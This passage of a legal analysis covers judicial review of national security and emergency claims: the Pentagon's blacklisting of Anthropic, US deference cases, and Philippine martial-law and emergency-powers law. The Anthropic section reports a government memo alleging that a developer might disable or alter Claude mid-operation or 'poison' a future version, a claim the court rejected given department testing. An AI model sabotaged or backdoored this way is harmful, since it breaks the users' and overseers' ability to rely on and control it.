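| Executive Order 14156 | A "national emergency", plus each agency's own emergency rules | Strained grid, rising demand | States led by Washington | Request to dismiss pending, July 2026 |
| Clean Air Act exemptions | Technology "not available"; national security interest | A statement of both conclusions | Environmental and community groups | No ruling reported, summer 2026 |
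| Federal Power Act orders | An emergency, such as a shortage of electricity | Shortages in parts of the Midwest | Michigan and environmental groups | Appeals court argument, May 2026 |
| Endangered Species Act exemption | "Necessary for reasons of national security" | Three lawsuits said to deter drilling | Environmental groups | Judge declined to postpone the meeting, March 2026; later suits undecided when last reported |

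### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government was penalizing an AI developer that insisted on its own safety limits, not excusing one from a safety duty. The case still matters to the engineer because a judge examined a national security finding about AI in detail and rejected it.

The Defense Department had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

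On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that she permanently blocked the designation. Her opinion is useful as a checklist for reviewing any order that rests on a security finding.

**The finding the statute requires.** Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The department wrote in its memo that Anthropic met this definition by insisting on restrictive contract terms. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and held that an open disagreement over a contract did not qualify. She said she would have reached the same conclusion even with "maximum deference" to the department.

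Secretary Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain this to committees in Congress. He wrote the required sentence but gave no reasons, and he sent the committees identical letters that didn't discuss alternatives. The department's rules also required a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, provided it instead while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government argued that these mistakes were harmless. Judge Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

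Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind it, is dated the following Monday. Every other document supporting the designation also dates from that Monday or later, except one vendor's report, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks. The engineer's lawyer should look for the same pattern. If the President signed on Thursday and the first memo connecting incident reports to the cyber crisis is dated Friday, he probably didn't rely on that memo.

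**The link between the danger and the measure.** Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the argument. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Even a real risk of poisoning would not have justified banning Claude at agencies with no role in national security.

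This part of the opinion partly answers the worry that judges can't follow technical arguments about AI. Lin needed to understand how the department receives, tests and replaces models, and two written declarations from Anthropic were enough. The government did not dispute them, which made her job easier. If each side had brought credible experts who disagreed about whether a model could hide a defect from testers, she would have had much more reason to defer.

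### Proving that the reason is a pretext

Lin also found that the government's reasons appeared to be a pretext, relying on the census ruling in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The judge in the 2020 border wall case had declined to extend that ruling to a president's declaration of emergency. In the census case, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he was adding a citizenship question because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had gone from agency to agency looking for one that would request it.

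The Supreme Court held that Ross had the power to ask about citizenship and that the evidence before him could support doing so. It still ruled against him, 5-4, because the reason he gave was "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". A pretext claim can therefore succeed even if an honest official could lawfully have made the same decision.

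The claim is hard to prove. Judges normally read only the agency's own record and look beyond it only after a strong showing of bad faith. Showing that an official wanted the result from the start is also not enough. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim where the Homeland Security Department had spent six weeks reconsidering its policy.

In Anthropic's case, Lin thought the evidence showed that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The analysis supporting the designation took one business day. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to compel its services, which would have meant that it was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The department's account of the danger also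 changed between two sworn statements made a week apart.

The engineer would want similar evidence. An email in which a White House aide asks for a security reason to drop the reporting rules would help her a great deal. So would proof that the government kept demanding incident reports for its own use while telling California that such reports were too dangerous to send. But she would probably need an agency as a defendant, and a win might not last. After the Supreme Court sent the census decision back to Ross, he could in principle have tried again with his real reason, though the printing deadline left him little time.

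Of Anthropic's claims, the engineer would be left with only those under the APA. The company won on free speech because the government had punished it for criticism, and on due process because it had no chance to respond before being blacklisted. An order that excuses developers from filing reports punishes nobody and takes nothing from the engineer that due process protects. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had acted ultra vires, partly because of *Dalton v. Specter*.

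### The model suspended in June

Like the designation, the government's suspension of a newly released Anthropic model in June 2026 restricted AI and did not lift a safety duty. In *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, Shivaram (2026) reported on 16 June a lot of confusion about what legal authority the administration had to suspend AI technology. It is still unclear which statute the government relied on, how long the suspension was meant to last, or whether any court reviewed it.

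This episode is a poor precedent for emergency power over AI, because a court can't compare an order with its legal basis until the government states that basis, and a company that complies without objecting never forces the government to state it. In March, Raul (2026) argued in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that Congress should write rules for frontier AI rather than leave them to the White House. He had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the earlier dispute, but the confusion in June makes his argument look stronger.

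### When courts defer

The Defense Department had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and challenges under that statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic did worse there. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused on 8 April to put that designation on hold. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk quoted them.

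That decision concerned only temporary relief, and the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The case was still undecided when Lin ruled in August.

A challenge to a suspension would meet the same argument about the harm a wrong decision could do. The engineer could reply that in her case either decision carries risks to public safety. But a judge who has only a few days to decide and is told that the country is under attack may well leave the order in place until the facts are clearer. A 90-day order could expire before the court rules on it.

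*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is the leading authority for deference. President Trump had restricted many people from eight countries, most of them majority-Muslim, from entering the United States. The statute lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he "finds" that it would be detrimental to the country's interests. The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions, 5-4. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause". The challengers quoted the President's campaign promise to keep Muslims out. The majority considered his statements but upheld the policy because it could reasonably be understood to rest on national security.

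The government would cite *Hawaii* against any claim that the cyber crisis was a pretext, and the case would help it most under a statute that requires only a presidential finding. But *Hawaii* concerned restrictions on foreigners seeking entry, an area where courts have long deferred to the elected branches. Incident reports from a California company to a California office fall far outside that area. The record in *Hawaii* was also much stronger, because several agencies had reviewed other countries' security practices before the President acted, and his 12-page proclamation explained the results. The Court called it more detailed than any earlier order under the same immigration statute. The one-page air pollution proclamations are weak by comparison, even if a court applies the same deferential test.

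The restrictions that survived in *Hawaii* were the administration's third attempt, after courts had blocked earlier versions that it had prepared less carefully. Similarly, a White House that lost the engineer's case in March could commission a proper study and sign a better order in June.

Courts also have reason to defer when the government has secret evidence. Judges can read classified documents privately, and the supply chain statute lets the Defense Department limit what it discloses. But in Anthropic's case the department filed the entire record publicly, so it could hardly claim that its real reasons were too sensitive to reveal. After a real cyberattack, the evidence might come from spies or intercepted messages, and the engineer might lose because of documents her lawyer never saw.

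A hostile remark does not always defeat a security claim. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reviewed an executive order ending collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national security grounds. Talking points issued with the order criticized the unions, but the court found that the order had a legitimate basis in national security and that the President would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished the case because the hostility toward Anthropic was in the challenged orders themselves.

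Even a successful challenge can leave the order in force. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have let a company respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. It sent the decision back without canceling the label because the error was procedural. Lin canceled Anthropic's designation partly because it also violated the statute's substantive requirements. An engineer who proved only that officials had skipped a procedural step might therefore win her case but still see no incident reports until the 90 days were over.

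### Do weak security claims use up trust?

Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the administration has made so many weak claims about emergencies and national security that courts "are starting to get more skeptical". In Legal Planet's *The National Security Scam*, he compares the claims to counterfeit bills, because a few might pass but a flood of them is hard to hide. He accepts that courts have traditionally had good reason to defer to such claims, but he argues that using them carelessly puts that deference at risk.

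Farber's main example is the ruling for Anthropic, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The department announced its conclusion before writing the analysis, then offered Anthropic a contract despite treating it as a saboteur. It would probably have lost on those facts under any president. Judge Lin decided the case on its own record and did not say that weak claims about oil or coal had made her doubt the claim about Anthropic. In the same dispute, three D.C. Circuit judges deferred to the military. Farber treated the environmental cases as unresolved.

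The loss of trust Farber describes could still happen without any change in the law. Judges usually presume that officials have acted properly unless someone produces clear evidence that they haven't. Judges have some discretion over how much evidence to require before ordering the government to hand over its emails, and a judge who has recently caught officials changing their story may require less. This would be hard to prove from the results alone, because a government that brings weaker cases will lose more of them even if judges trust it as much as before. Better evidence would be a court rejecting a well-documented claim that earlier courts would have accepted, but Farber doesn't offer an example.

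If he turns out to be right, officials facing a genuine AI emergency would bear the consequences. If foreign hackers really were using incident reports to find weaknesses in American models, the government's lawyers would be asking for trust in much the same words others had used about Gulf oil wells. They would be wise to give the judge the evidence on the first day, under seal if necessary, and to ask for the shortest suspension that would deal with the leak.

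## How Philippine courts came to review emergency powers

The 1987 Philippine Constitution settles questions that American courts have left open. Article VIII, section 1 requires courts to decide whether any branch of government has gravely abused its discretion. Article VII, section 18 lets any citizen ask the Supreme Court to examine the facts behind a declaration of martial law. The drafters wrote both clauses because, for most of the previous 80 years, Philippine courts had accepted the executive's word that an emergency existed.

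### When the executive's finding was final

In January 1905, when the Philippines was an American colony, Governor-General Luke Wright suspended the writ of habeas corpus in the provinces of Cavite and Batangas. The writ is the order by which a judge makes officials justify a detention. Wright said he did this because armed bands were extorting money from villagers and attacking the police. An act of the US Congress allowed such a suspension only during a rebellion, insurrection or invasion, and only when public safety required it. Felix Barcelon, whom the Constabulary was holding in Batangas, asked the Philippine Supreme Court to free him. His lawyers said the province had no insurrection and its courts were working normally.

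In *Barcelon v. Baker* (1905), Justice Johnson held that judges could ask only whether Congress had granted the power and whether officials had followed the terms of the grant. They could not investigate whether an insurrection existed. He imagined a foreign fleet landing troops in a remote harbor and the local governor telegraphing the news to Manila. If a detainee could then deny the invasion in court, judges might have to call officers away from the fighting to testify. Johnson also thought that the government, with officials all over the islands, could find out the truth better than a court could. When Barcelon's lawyers objected that officials might invent an insurrection to oppress people, Johnson answered that courts could not assume such motives.

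Barcelon's side appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, but officials ended the suspension before the appeal got under way. In *Fisher v. Baker* (1906), the Court ruled that the question had become moot.

The Philippine court took the same position after independence. On 18 October 1950 military agents in Manila arrested Maximino Montenegro, whom they accused of helping a communist organization in acts of rebellion. Four days later President Elpidio Quirino suspended the writ of habeas corpus for people detained for rebellion, insurrection or sedition. Montenegro's father sued. On 30 August 1952, in *Montenegro v. Castañeda*, Justice Bengzon ruled that the president's decision was "final and conclusive" on the courts. He added that even if the decision were only presumed correct, the father had not overcome that presumption.

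Bengzon did disregard the proclamation's reference to sedition. He treated it as a mistake because the constitution then in force did not list sedition as a ground for suspending the writ. This did not help Montenegro, whom the government was also holding for rebellion. But it shows that even a very deferential court would compare an emergency order with the text that authorized it. A litigant in 1952 could have won by showing that the president had cited a ground the constitution did not contain, but not by showing that the president's claim of a permitted ground was false.

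### *Lansang* and the test of arbitrariness

On 21 August 1971, someone threw two grenades onto the platform at an opposition rally in Plaza Miranda, Manila. The explosions killed eight people and injured nearly all of the Liberal Party's candidates for the coming election. President Ferdinand Marcos blamed communist rebels and suspended the writ of habeas corpus throughout the country. The Constabulary began arresting activists and students without warrants, and several of those arrested went to court. The government replied that *Barcelon* and *Montenegro* made the President's finding conclusive.

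Chief Justice Roberto Concepcion (1971), in *Lansang v. Garcia*, rejected that argument, and the justices were unanimous on this point. The constitution allowed a suspension only if there was an invasion, insurrection or rebellion, or imminent danger of one, and only if public safety required it. Concepcion reasoned that these limits would be meaningless if no court could review whether the president had kept to them. He also thought *Barcelon* was a weak precedent because it relied on *Martin v. Mott*, the 1827 American militia case that Judge Ho used again in 2026. In Concepcion's view, a president has broader power to call out troops than to suspend the writ, and suspending the writ endangers individual freedom more.

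The Court also found a way to hear secret evidence. Over two days in October, generals briefed the justices on classified information behind closed doors. Three lawyers for the detainees attended and could question the officers, and both sides then filed comments on what they had heard. American officials who say that a president can't safely explain an emergency to a judge would have to show why a similar arrangement would not work for them.

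The Court claimed the power to review the facts but chose a lenient test. Concepcion wrote that its function was "merely to check — not to supplant" the President. He adopted the standard proposed by the government's lawyer, under which judges ask whether the president acted arbitrarily, not whether he was right. Concepcion declined to require the "substantial evidence" that courts demand of administrative agencies, because presidents don't hold hearings before they suspend the writ.

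Marcos passed this test easily. The Court treated the existence of the New People's Army, the communists' armed wing, as proof of a rebellion. The detainees argued that this army was too small to endanger the public, but Concepcion cited intelligence reports that the insurgents had killed five mayors and 20 village captains, and that an allied youth group had 245 chapters. He reasoned that the danger would be serious if the army struck while those chapters were staging violent demonstrations, and that the President had to forestall that possibility "no matter how remote".

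The Court was also lenient about the wording of Marcos's proclamation. The first version described a conspiracy to rebel but did not clearly state that anyone was rebelling. Nine days later, he issued a new version stating that the rebels were "actually engaged" in an insurrection, and the Court treated the original flaw as one of form. In the United States, the engineer's easy first step was to check the Thursday order for missing findings. *Lansang* suggests that a Philippine president could add such findings after issuing the order.

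The detainees still gained something from the case. By early October Marcos had restored the writ in 48 provinces, and in November the military released nine of the people whose detention was before the Court, three of them because it had too little evidence to prosecute. Nobody can show that the lawsuits caused these changes, but officials had to account for each prisoner while the Court was reviewing the cases.

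### The retreat under Marcos

Nine months after *Lansang*, Marcos put the whole country under martial law. Soldiers arrested opposition politicians, including Senators Benigno Aquino Jr. and Jose Diokno, who had been one of the three lawyers at the *Lansang* briefing.

In *Aquino v. Enrile* (1974), the Supreme Court dismissed the prisoners' petitions. One of the opinions (Supreme Court of the Philippines, 1974) framed the issue as whether the President's finding that martial law was necessary was political and therefore final, or whether courts could review it for arbitrariness. Five justices thought the question was political, while four would have followed *Lansang*. Marcos had also secured a new constitution in 1973, and its clause keeping his earlier proclamations in force gave the Court another reason not to interfere with martial law. The military had released Diokno six days before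 the ruling, and most of the justices considered his case moot.

In *Garcia-Padilla v. Enrile* (1983), the Court went further, expressly abandoning *Lansang* and returning to *Barcelon* and *Montenegro*. Marcos had formally lifted martial law in 1981 but kept the writ suspended for people accused of rebellion and related crimes, and he had them held under "presidential commitment orders". In July 1982 the Constabulary arrested a group of people meeting at a doctor's house in Nueva Vizcaya, and the mother of one of them sued. The Court held that judges could not review the commitment order. In *Morales v. Enrile*, decided the same month, one opinion defended *Lansang*, but nine justices kept to the *Garcia-Padilla* position.

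*Lansang* had therefore protected the courts' power to review an emergency for less than 12 years, and it was in doubt for most of that time. Because it was only a precedent, a later majority could discard it. The drafters of the next constitution wrote that power into the text.

### Two tests in the 1987 Constitution

Marcos lost power in February 1986. President Corazon Aquino, the widow of Senator Aquino, appointed a commission to write a new constitution, and voters ratified it a year later. Commissioner Roberto Concepcion, who had written *Lansang*, sponsored the article on the courts. He told the commission that, under martial law, the government had defeated one case after another by pleading the political question doctrine.

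His answer was Article VIII, section 1, which defines judicial power to include the duty to settle disputes over enforceable rights and to determine whether any branch or instrumentality of government has committed "grave abuse of discretion amounting to lack or excess of jurisdiction". Philippine courts use that phrase for a decision so capricious or arbitrary that the official has in effect evaded a legal duty or acted without legal power, not for an ordinary mistake. Because the clause imposes a duty, a court can't decline a case just because it is politically awkward.

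Article VII, section 18 governs martial law and the suspension of the writ. The drafters removed "imminent danger" as a ground, so the president may now act only during an actual invasion or rebellion, and only when public safety requires it. Either measure lasts no more than 60 days unless Congress extends it. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours, and Congress can revoke the measure by a vote that the president cannot set aside. Any citizen may ask the Supreme Court to review the "sufficiency of the factual basis" for the measure, and the Court must rule within 30 days of the filing.

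In *Lagman v. Medialdea*, the 2017 case on martial law in Mindanao, the government tried to merge the two tests. It argued that a section 18 petition was just another complaint of grave abuse of discretion, so the Court should ask only whether the President had acted arbitrarily. Justice Del Castillo (2017) rejected this argument, writing that the standard would "emasculate" the Court's task because the drafters had added section 18 as an extra safeguard on top of Article VIII.

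| | Grave abuse of discretion | Sufficiency of the factual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article VIII, section 1 | Article VII, section 18 |
| Acts covered | Those of any branch or instrumentality of government | Martial law, suspension of the writ, and extensions of either |
| Who may sue | Normally someone with a direct injury, though courts relax this | Any citizen |
| What the court asks | Whether the act was capricious, arbitrary or outside the official's powers | Whether the president had enough facts to believe that there was an invasion or rebellion and that public safety required the measure |
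| Deadline for a ruling | No special emergency deadline | 30 days from filing |

Even during martial law, an order that lifted a safety duty would normally fall under Article VIII, because section 18 covers the suspension of the writ and not of other laws. In *Lagman*, the Court declined to examine the general orders and other orders that officials issue after a proclamation, and said that unlawful acts under them belong in a separate proceeding. A citizen who thought a president had used martial law to excuse AI companies from their duties might therefore need two cases, and the 30-day deadline would apply only to the one about the proclamation.

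### What is left of the political question

The 1987 Constitution narrowed the political question doctrine without abolishing it. In *Marcos v. Manglapus* (1989), President Aquino had refused to let former president Ferdinand Marcos return from exile in Hawaii because she feared he would destabilize the country. No statute or constitutional clause expressly gave her that power, but the Court held, 8-7, that it came with her general responsibility for the country's safety.

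The justices reviewed Aquino's judgment of the danger. They heard a private briefing from the military chief of staff and the national security adviser, with both sides represented, and found enough facts behind her decision to rule out grave abuse. Justice Isagani Cruz, one of the dissenters, thought the government had not proved the threat. *Manglapus* is probably the best guide to how the Court would treat a security reason for suspending a safety duty. The Court would ask for some facts, and might accept fairly general ones. A challenger would be in a stronger position than Marcos, who had to argue against a power that the Court inferred from the president's office. A president who lifts a duty already set by statute has to find authority to do so.

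In *Francisco v. House of Representatives* (2003), the Court explained how to recognize a question that remains political. The constitution forbids the House to start impeachment proceedings against the same official more than once in a year. Members filed a second complaint against Chief Justice Hilario Davide less than five months after the first, under House rules that defined the start of proceedings in a way that allowed it. The Court struck down those rules and barred the complaint. It asked whether the constitution limited the power in question, and held that courts must enforce any such limits. But it refused to decide whether the charges against Davide were serious enough to be impeachable, because the constitution leaves that to Congress.

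The government's side in *Francisco* cited *Nixon v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court declined to review how the Senate had tried a judge. The Philippine court answered that the Philippine constitution sets more specific limits on impeachment and expressly requires judges to review abuses.

The Court applied the one-year rule again in July 2025, to the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte. The House had not acted on three complaints against her when more than a third of its members endorsed a fourth, which was enough to send it straight to the Senate for trial. The Court held without dissent that the earlier complaints counted under the rule, so the fourth came too soon, and that the House had also denied her due process. It did not clear her of the charges. The Court decided this highly political dispute because the constitution contained a time limit and procedural protections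 that judges could apply.

Where the Court finds no such limit, it still declines to intervene. In *Vinuya v. Romulo* (2010), elderly women whom Japanese soldiers had raped and held captive during the Second World War asked the Court to make the government press their claims for compensation. The Court held that the constitution leaves that decision to the executive because it affects relations with Japan. It noted that judges may still interpret treaties, and that a case isn't political just because it involves foreign affairs.

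*Ocampo v. Enriquez* (2016) arose from President Rodrigo Duterte's decision to allow Marcos's burial in the national heroes' cemetery. Former political prisoners and other victims of martial law sued. The Court held, 9-5, that the decision was a political question, but it also examined the laws the challengers cited and concluded that none of them prohibited the burial. It is therefore hard to tell whether the Court refused to review the decision or reviewed and approved it. A later litigant can still cite *Ocampo* as a case in which the judges checked the statutes.

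These rulings make the wording of a claim very important. If someone challenged a suspension of AI safety duties by arguing that the president had misjudged competition with foreign companies, the government would cite *Vinuya* and *Ocampo*. A claim that a statute imposed the duties and no law let the president suspend them would be much closer to *Francisco*. That is the safer argument in the United States too, but a Philippine judge has less freedom to decline to rule on it.

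### Martial law in Mindanao

On 23 May 2017, fighting broke out between government forces and the Maute Group, which flew the flag of Islamic State, in Marawi, a city on the southern island of Mindanao. That night President Duterte declared martial law and suspended the writ of habeas corpus across Mindanao and its neighboring islands. Five members of Congress, including Edcel Lagman, petitioned the Supreme Court on 5 June, and two groups of citizens followed. The Court heard three days of argument and ruled on 4 July, one day before the deadline.

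Del Castillo first dealt with an earlier case in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines had declined to decide whether a proclamation of martial law was valid. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo had declared martial law in one province in 2009 and withdrawn it about a week later. The Court declined to rule partly because it thought that the president and Congress act together on martial law, and Arroyo had withdrawn the measure before Congress could review it. In *Lagman*, the Court set that reasoning aside and held that it can review martial law without waiting for Congress.

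The Court then held that the president must have probable cause to believe that there is an actual rebellion or invasion, which it explained as evidence that one more likely than not exists. "Rebellion" has its criminal code meaning, a public armed uprising intended to remove territory from the government's control or to deprive the president or Congress of their powers. The Court took the probable cause standard from Justice Antonio Carpio's dissent in the Arroyo case. As written, it is stricter than the standard in *Lansang*, where a remote possibility was enough to show that public safety required the suspension.

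But the majority also limited the information that the Court would consider:

- It would look only at what the President knew when he signed the proclamation. Later events could help the justices understand those facts but could not count as part of the basis for the decision.
- It would look for those facts in the proclamation and in his written report to Congress. The President decides what goes into both, and nobody can force him to disclose intelligence.
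- It would judge the facts as a whole. Some of them could be false as long as the others showed a rebellion and a danger to the public.

The last two limits hurt the petitioners' case. They alleged that the President's report contained several false claims, including that the fighters had overrun a hospital, ransacked a bank and burned a school. They cited news interviews with the head of the hospital and others. The Court rejected the interviews as hearsay, and added that the petitioners had disputed only five of the many incidents in the report. The President, however, could rely on intelligence from sources he did not have to name.

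The Court also would not consider whether a milder measure would have been enough, because it thought the choice among calling out troops, suspending the writ and declaring martial law belongs to the president. It let the president decide how much territory to cover as well. Del Castillo gave the example of gunmen seizing the Supreme Court's compound in Manila. Other rebels might be hiding in the hospital or school nearby, so he thought a president could reasonably put the whole metropolitan area under martial law.

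### Had the review become too weak?

Eleven of the 15 justices upheld the proclamation in full. Three of the four dissenters objected only to its geographic scope. Chief Justice Sereno, in her *Dissenting Opinion* (2017), accepted that an actual rebellion existed but found too little evidence to justify martial law throughout Mindanao. Carpio would have limited it to Marawi. Justice Marvic Leonen would have struck it down altogether because, in his view, the facts showed terrorism, not rebellion.

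Carpio and the majority agreed on the standard of proof but disagreed about which events could meet it. An opinion in a later case (Supreme Court of the Philippines, 2019) summarizes his view that the evidence should come from events during or immediately before the proclamation. The majority let the President decide how far back to go, as long as the older events were connected to the current situation. It counted a 2013 siege in Zamboanga City and a series of bombings elsewhere in Mindanao. Carpio's objection is serious because a president can always find such incidents on an island with a decades-old insurgency.

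Leonen objected more broadly that section 18 required the justices to test the government's evidence, and that the majority had largely taken the military's word for it. The majority replied that a president facing an armed attack has no time to verify every report, and that judges have no investigators of their own. It also pointed out that Congress can look into the accuracy of the report and consider later events, which the Court would not do. Congressional review is a weak safeguard when Congress supports the president. Both houses had already endorsed this proclamation, and Congress later extended martial law three times, until the end of 2019.

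The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about method. A court that reads only the facts a president chose to publish, and excuses the false ones, will rarely find the remaining facts insufficient. The majority refused to apply an arbitrariness test, but a president who would pass that test would usually pass the majority's test too. The result is easier to defend because the crisis was real. According to Del Castillo, the fighting had killed 418 people by the day of the ruling. It is still unknown how the Court would treat a doubtful crisis.

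In December 2017 the Supreme Court of the Philippines refused to reconsider its ruling, repeating that the constitution requires the proclamation's factual basis to be sufficient, not accurate. Carpio again addressed the proclamation's territorial reach in another *Dissenting Opinion* (2017).

*Lagman* still gives a citizen more judicial review than an American plaintiff could count on. The Court heard the case within a month, held a closed session on the military's evidence, and compared the President's account with a legal definition of rebellion. In the 2020 border wall case, by contrast, an American judge declined to consider whether an emergency existed.

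### Standing and the Rule 65 petition

Any citizen can file a section 18 petition. In *Lagman*, the members of Congress who petitioned had not stated that they were suing as citizens, but the Court pointed out that members of Congress must be citizens.

The usual rule on who may bring a claim of grave abuse resembles the American one. The plaintiff must have a personal and substantial interest, and must have suffered a direct injury or be about to. But Philippine courts treat this rule as one they may relax, and they often do when a case raises issues of "transcendental importance", meaning that the public interest in an answer is so strong that the court should give one even though the plaintiff has no injury of his own.

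*Integrated Bar of the Philippines v. Zamora* (2000) is a typical example. President Joseph Estrada had ordered Marines to join police patrols around Manila. The national lawyers' association sued, arguing that this blurred the line between civilian and military authority. The Court found that the association had not shown that the patrols harmed any of its members, but decided the case anyway because the issue was serious. It ruled for Estrada.

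In *Francisco*, the Court listed three considerations that help to decide whether an issue is important enough:

1. whether public money or property is involved;
2. whether an official has clearly disregarded a prohibition in the constitution or a statute;
3. whether anyone else has a more direct interest in suing.

The first factor would probably weigh against a challenge to an order excusing AI developers from reporting incidents, because the order would cost the treasury almost nothing. The second would depend on how clearly a statute limited the president's power to suspend the reporting duty. The third would favor the challenger, because the developers directly affected by the order benefit from it and so have little reason to sue.

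Even when the Court relaxes standing, it requires a real dispute. In *Falcis v. Civil Registrar General* (2019), a lawyer asked the Court to recognize same-sex marriage, but he had never applied for a marriage license, so no official had refused him one. The Court dismissed the petition despite the importance of the subject. A challenge to an AI suspension that a president had only discussed would probably fail for the same reason.

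Petitioners usually raise a claim of grave abuse under Rule 65 of the Rules of Court. They can seek certiorari to have a court annul an act, or prohibition to have it stop an official from continuing. They must show that they have no other plain, speedy and adequate remedy, and they generally have 60 days to file a certiorari petition. As written, Rule 65 allows certiorari only against bodies that act somewhat like courts, and an official issuing an emergency order does not act like one. But in *Araullo v. Aquino* (2014), a case about government spending, the Supreme Court held that Article VIII makes both remedies available against grave abuse by any branch, whatever function it is performing.

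Philippine presidents are immune from suit while in office, so petitioners normally name the executive secretary, such as Salvador Medialdea under Duterte, or the department that carries out the order. The emergency order stays in effect after the petition is filed unless the court issues a temporary restraining order or an injunction.

The petitioner also has to choose a court. Regional trial courts, the Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court can all hear Rule 65 petitions, and people who regard their case as urgent tend to file directly in the Supreme Court. In *Gios-Samar v. Department of Transportation and Communications* (2019), a dispute over airport contracts, the Supreme Court warned that a case's transcendental importance does not justify this if the case depends on disputed facts, because the Court does not take evidence as a trial court does. A petitioner could reasonably start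 in the Supreme Court if the only argument was that no law let the president suspend a safety duty, but a petitioner who wanted to prove that the cyber crisis was a pretext would probably have to start in a lower court, present witnesses and wait longer for a decision.

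## Philippine emergencies short of martial law, and technology duties

A Philippine president who wanted to excuse AI companies from a legal duty would have little reason to declare martial law, which requires an actual invasion or rebellion. A state of national emergency is easier to declare. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo declared one in 2006, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. declared one over energy in March 2026.

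Without martial law, the special review under section 18 would not apply, and a challenger would have to bring an ordinary claim of grave abuse of discretion. The main question in such a case is usually what legal authority the president had to lift the duty.

### Congress holds the emergency powers

Article VI, section 23(2) of the Constitution lets Congress pass a law giving the president emergency powers for a limited period during a war or other national emergency. Congress may add restrictions, and the president must use the powers to carry out a national policy that Congress has declared. The powers end when Congress next adjourns, unless it withdraws them earlier by resolution.

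Article XII, section 17 lets "the State" temporarily take over or direct a privately owned public utility or a business "affected with public interest" in a national emergency. A large data center might be such a business. But in *David v. Arroyo*, G.R. No. 171396 (2006), the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that "the State" here means Congress, so a president needs a statute before taking over a company. The clause would also be an odd basis for suspending a safety duty, because it lets the government run a business but does not mention releasing the business from the law.

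Under the Civil Code, executive orders are valid only if they are not contrary to the laws or the Constitution. An order excusing companies from a statute is contrary to that statute unless Congress has allowed it in another law.

### Soldiers, and declarations that change nothing

A president can call out the armed forces without asking Congress whenever necessary to suppress lawless violence, invasion or rebellion. This is the mildest of the president's three military powers, and courts review it lightly. In *Integrated Bar of the Philippines v. Zamora*, which concerned Marines on police patrols, the Court required challengers to show that the decision was "totally bereft of factual basis". It also refused to investigate beyond what the parties had filed. A president would pass that test more easily than the probable cause test in *Lagman*. But the power only lets the president deploy soldiers,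 which would not help to suspend a reporting rule.

In *Sanlakas v. Reyes* (2004), the Court held that President Arroyo's declaration of a "state of rebellion" added nothing to her existing power to call out troops. She issued the declaration after about 300 junior officers and soldiers occupied an apartment complex in Makati, Manila's business district, in July 2003, and she lifted it a few days later. Summarizing *Sanlakas* in a later case, the Court called such a declaration "harmless, without legal significance".

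A declaration can matter in other cases because the Administrative Code lets a president proclaim that a condition exists when a specific law or regulation depends on that condition. If a statute lets a regulator act "during a national emergency", the declaration may allow the regulator to use that power. If no statute refers to an emergency, declaring a "state of national AI emergency" would leave every company's duties unchanged.

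### Proclamation 1017

On 24 February 2006, the 20th anniversary of the uprising that removed the elder Marcos, President Arroyo declared a state of national emergency in Proclamation 1017. She alleged that communists, rebellious soldiers and opposition politicians were conspiring to bring down the government. Her lawyers later told the Supreme Court that officers charged over the 2003 mutiny had escaped from detention, that the authorities had recaptured one of them in a communist safe house, and that they had also found a plan to assassinate the President at a military academy reunion.

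Officials used the proclamation for much more than calling out troops. They canceled rally permits, and the police broke up marches. Officers arrested Randolf David, a professor and newspaper columnist, without a warrant and held him for seven hours. Shortly after midnight, police raided the *Daily Tribune*, a newspaper critical of the government, also without a warrant.

The President lifted the emergency on 3 March, and the government argued that the seven petitions against it were now moot. The Court decided them anyway. It found that the petitions alleged serious constitutional violations of great public interest, that officials needed guidance, and that the same thing could happen again. The vote was 11-3, according to JURIST's *Philippines high court upholds state of emergency proclamation* (2006). The majority divided the proclamation into three parts:

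1. **The order to suppress lawless violence.** The Court upheld this as a use of the calling-out power. It applied the test from *Zamora*, and the challengers had produced nothing to refute the government's account.
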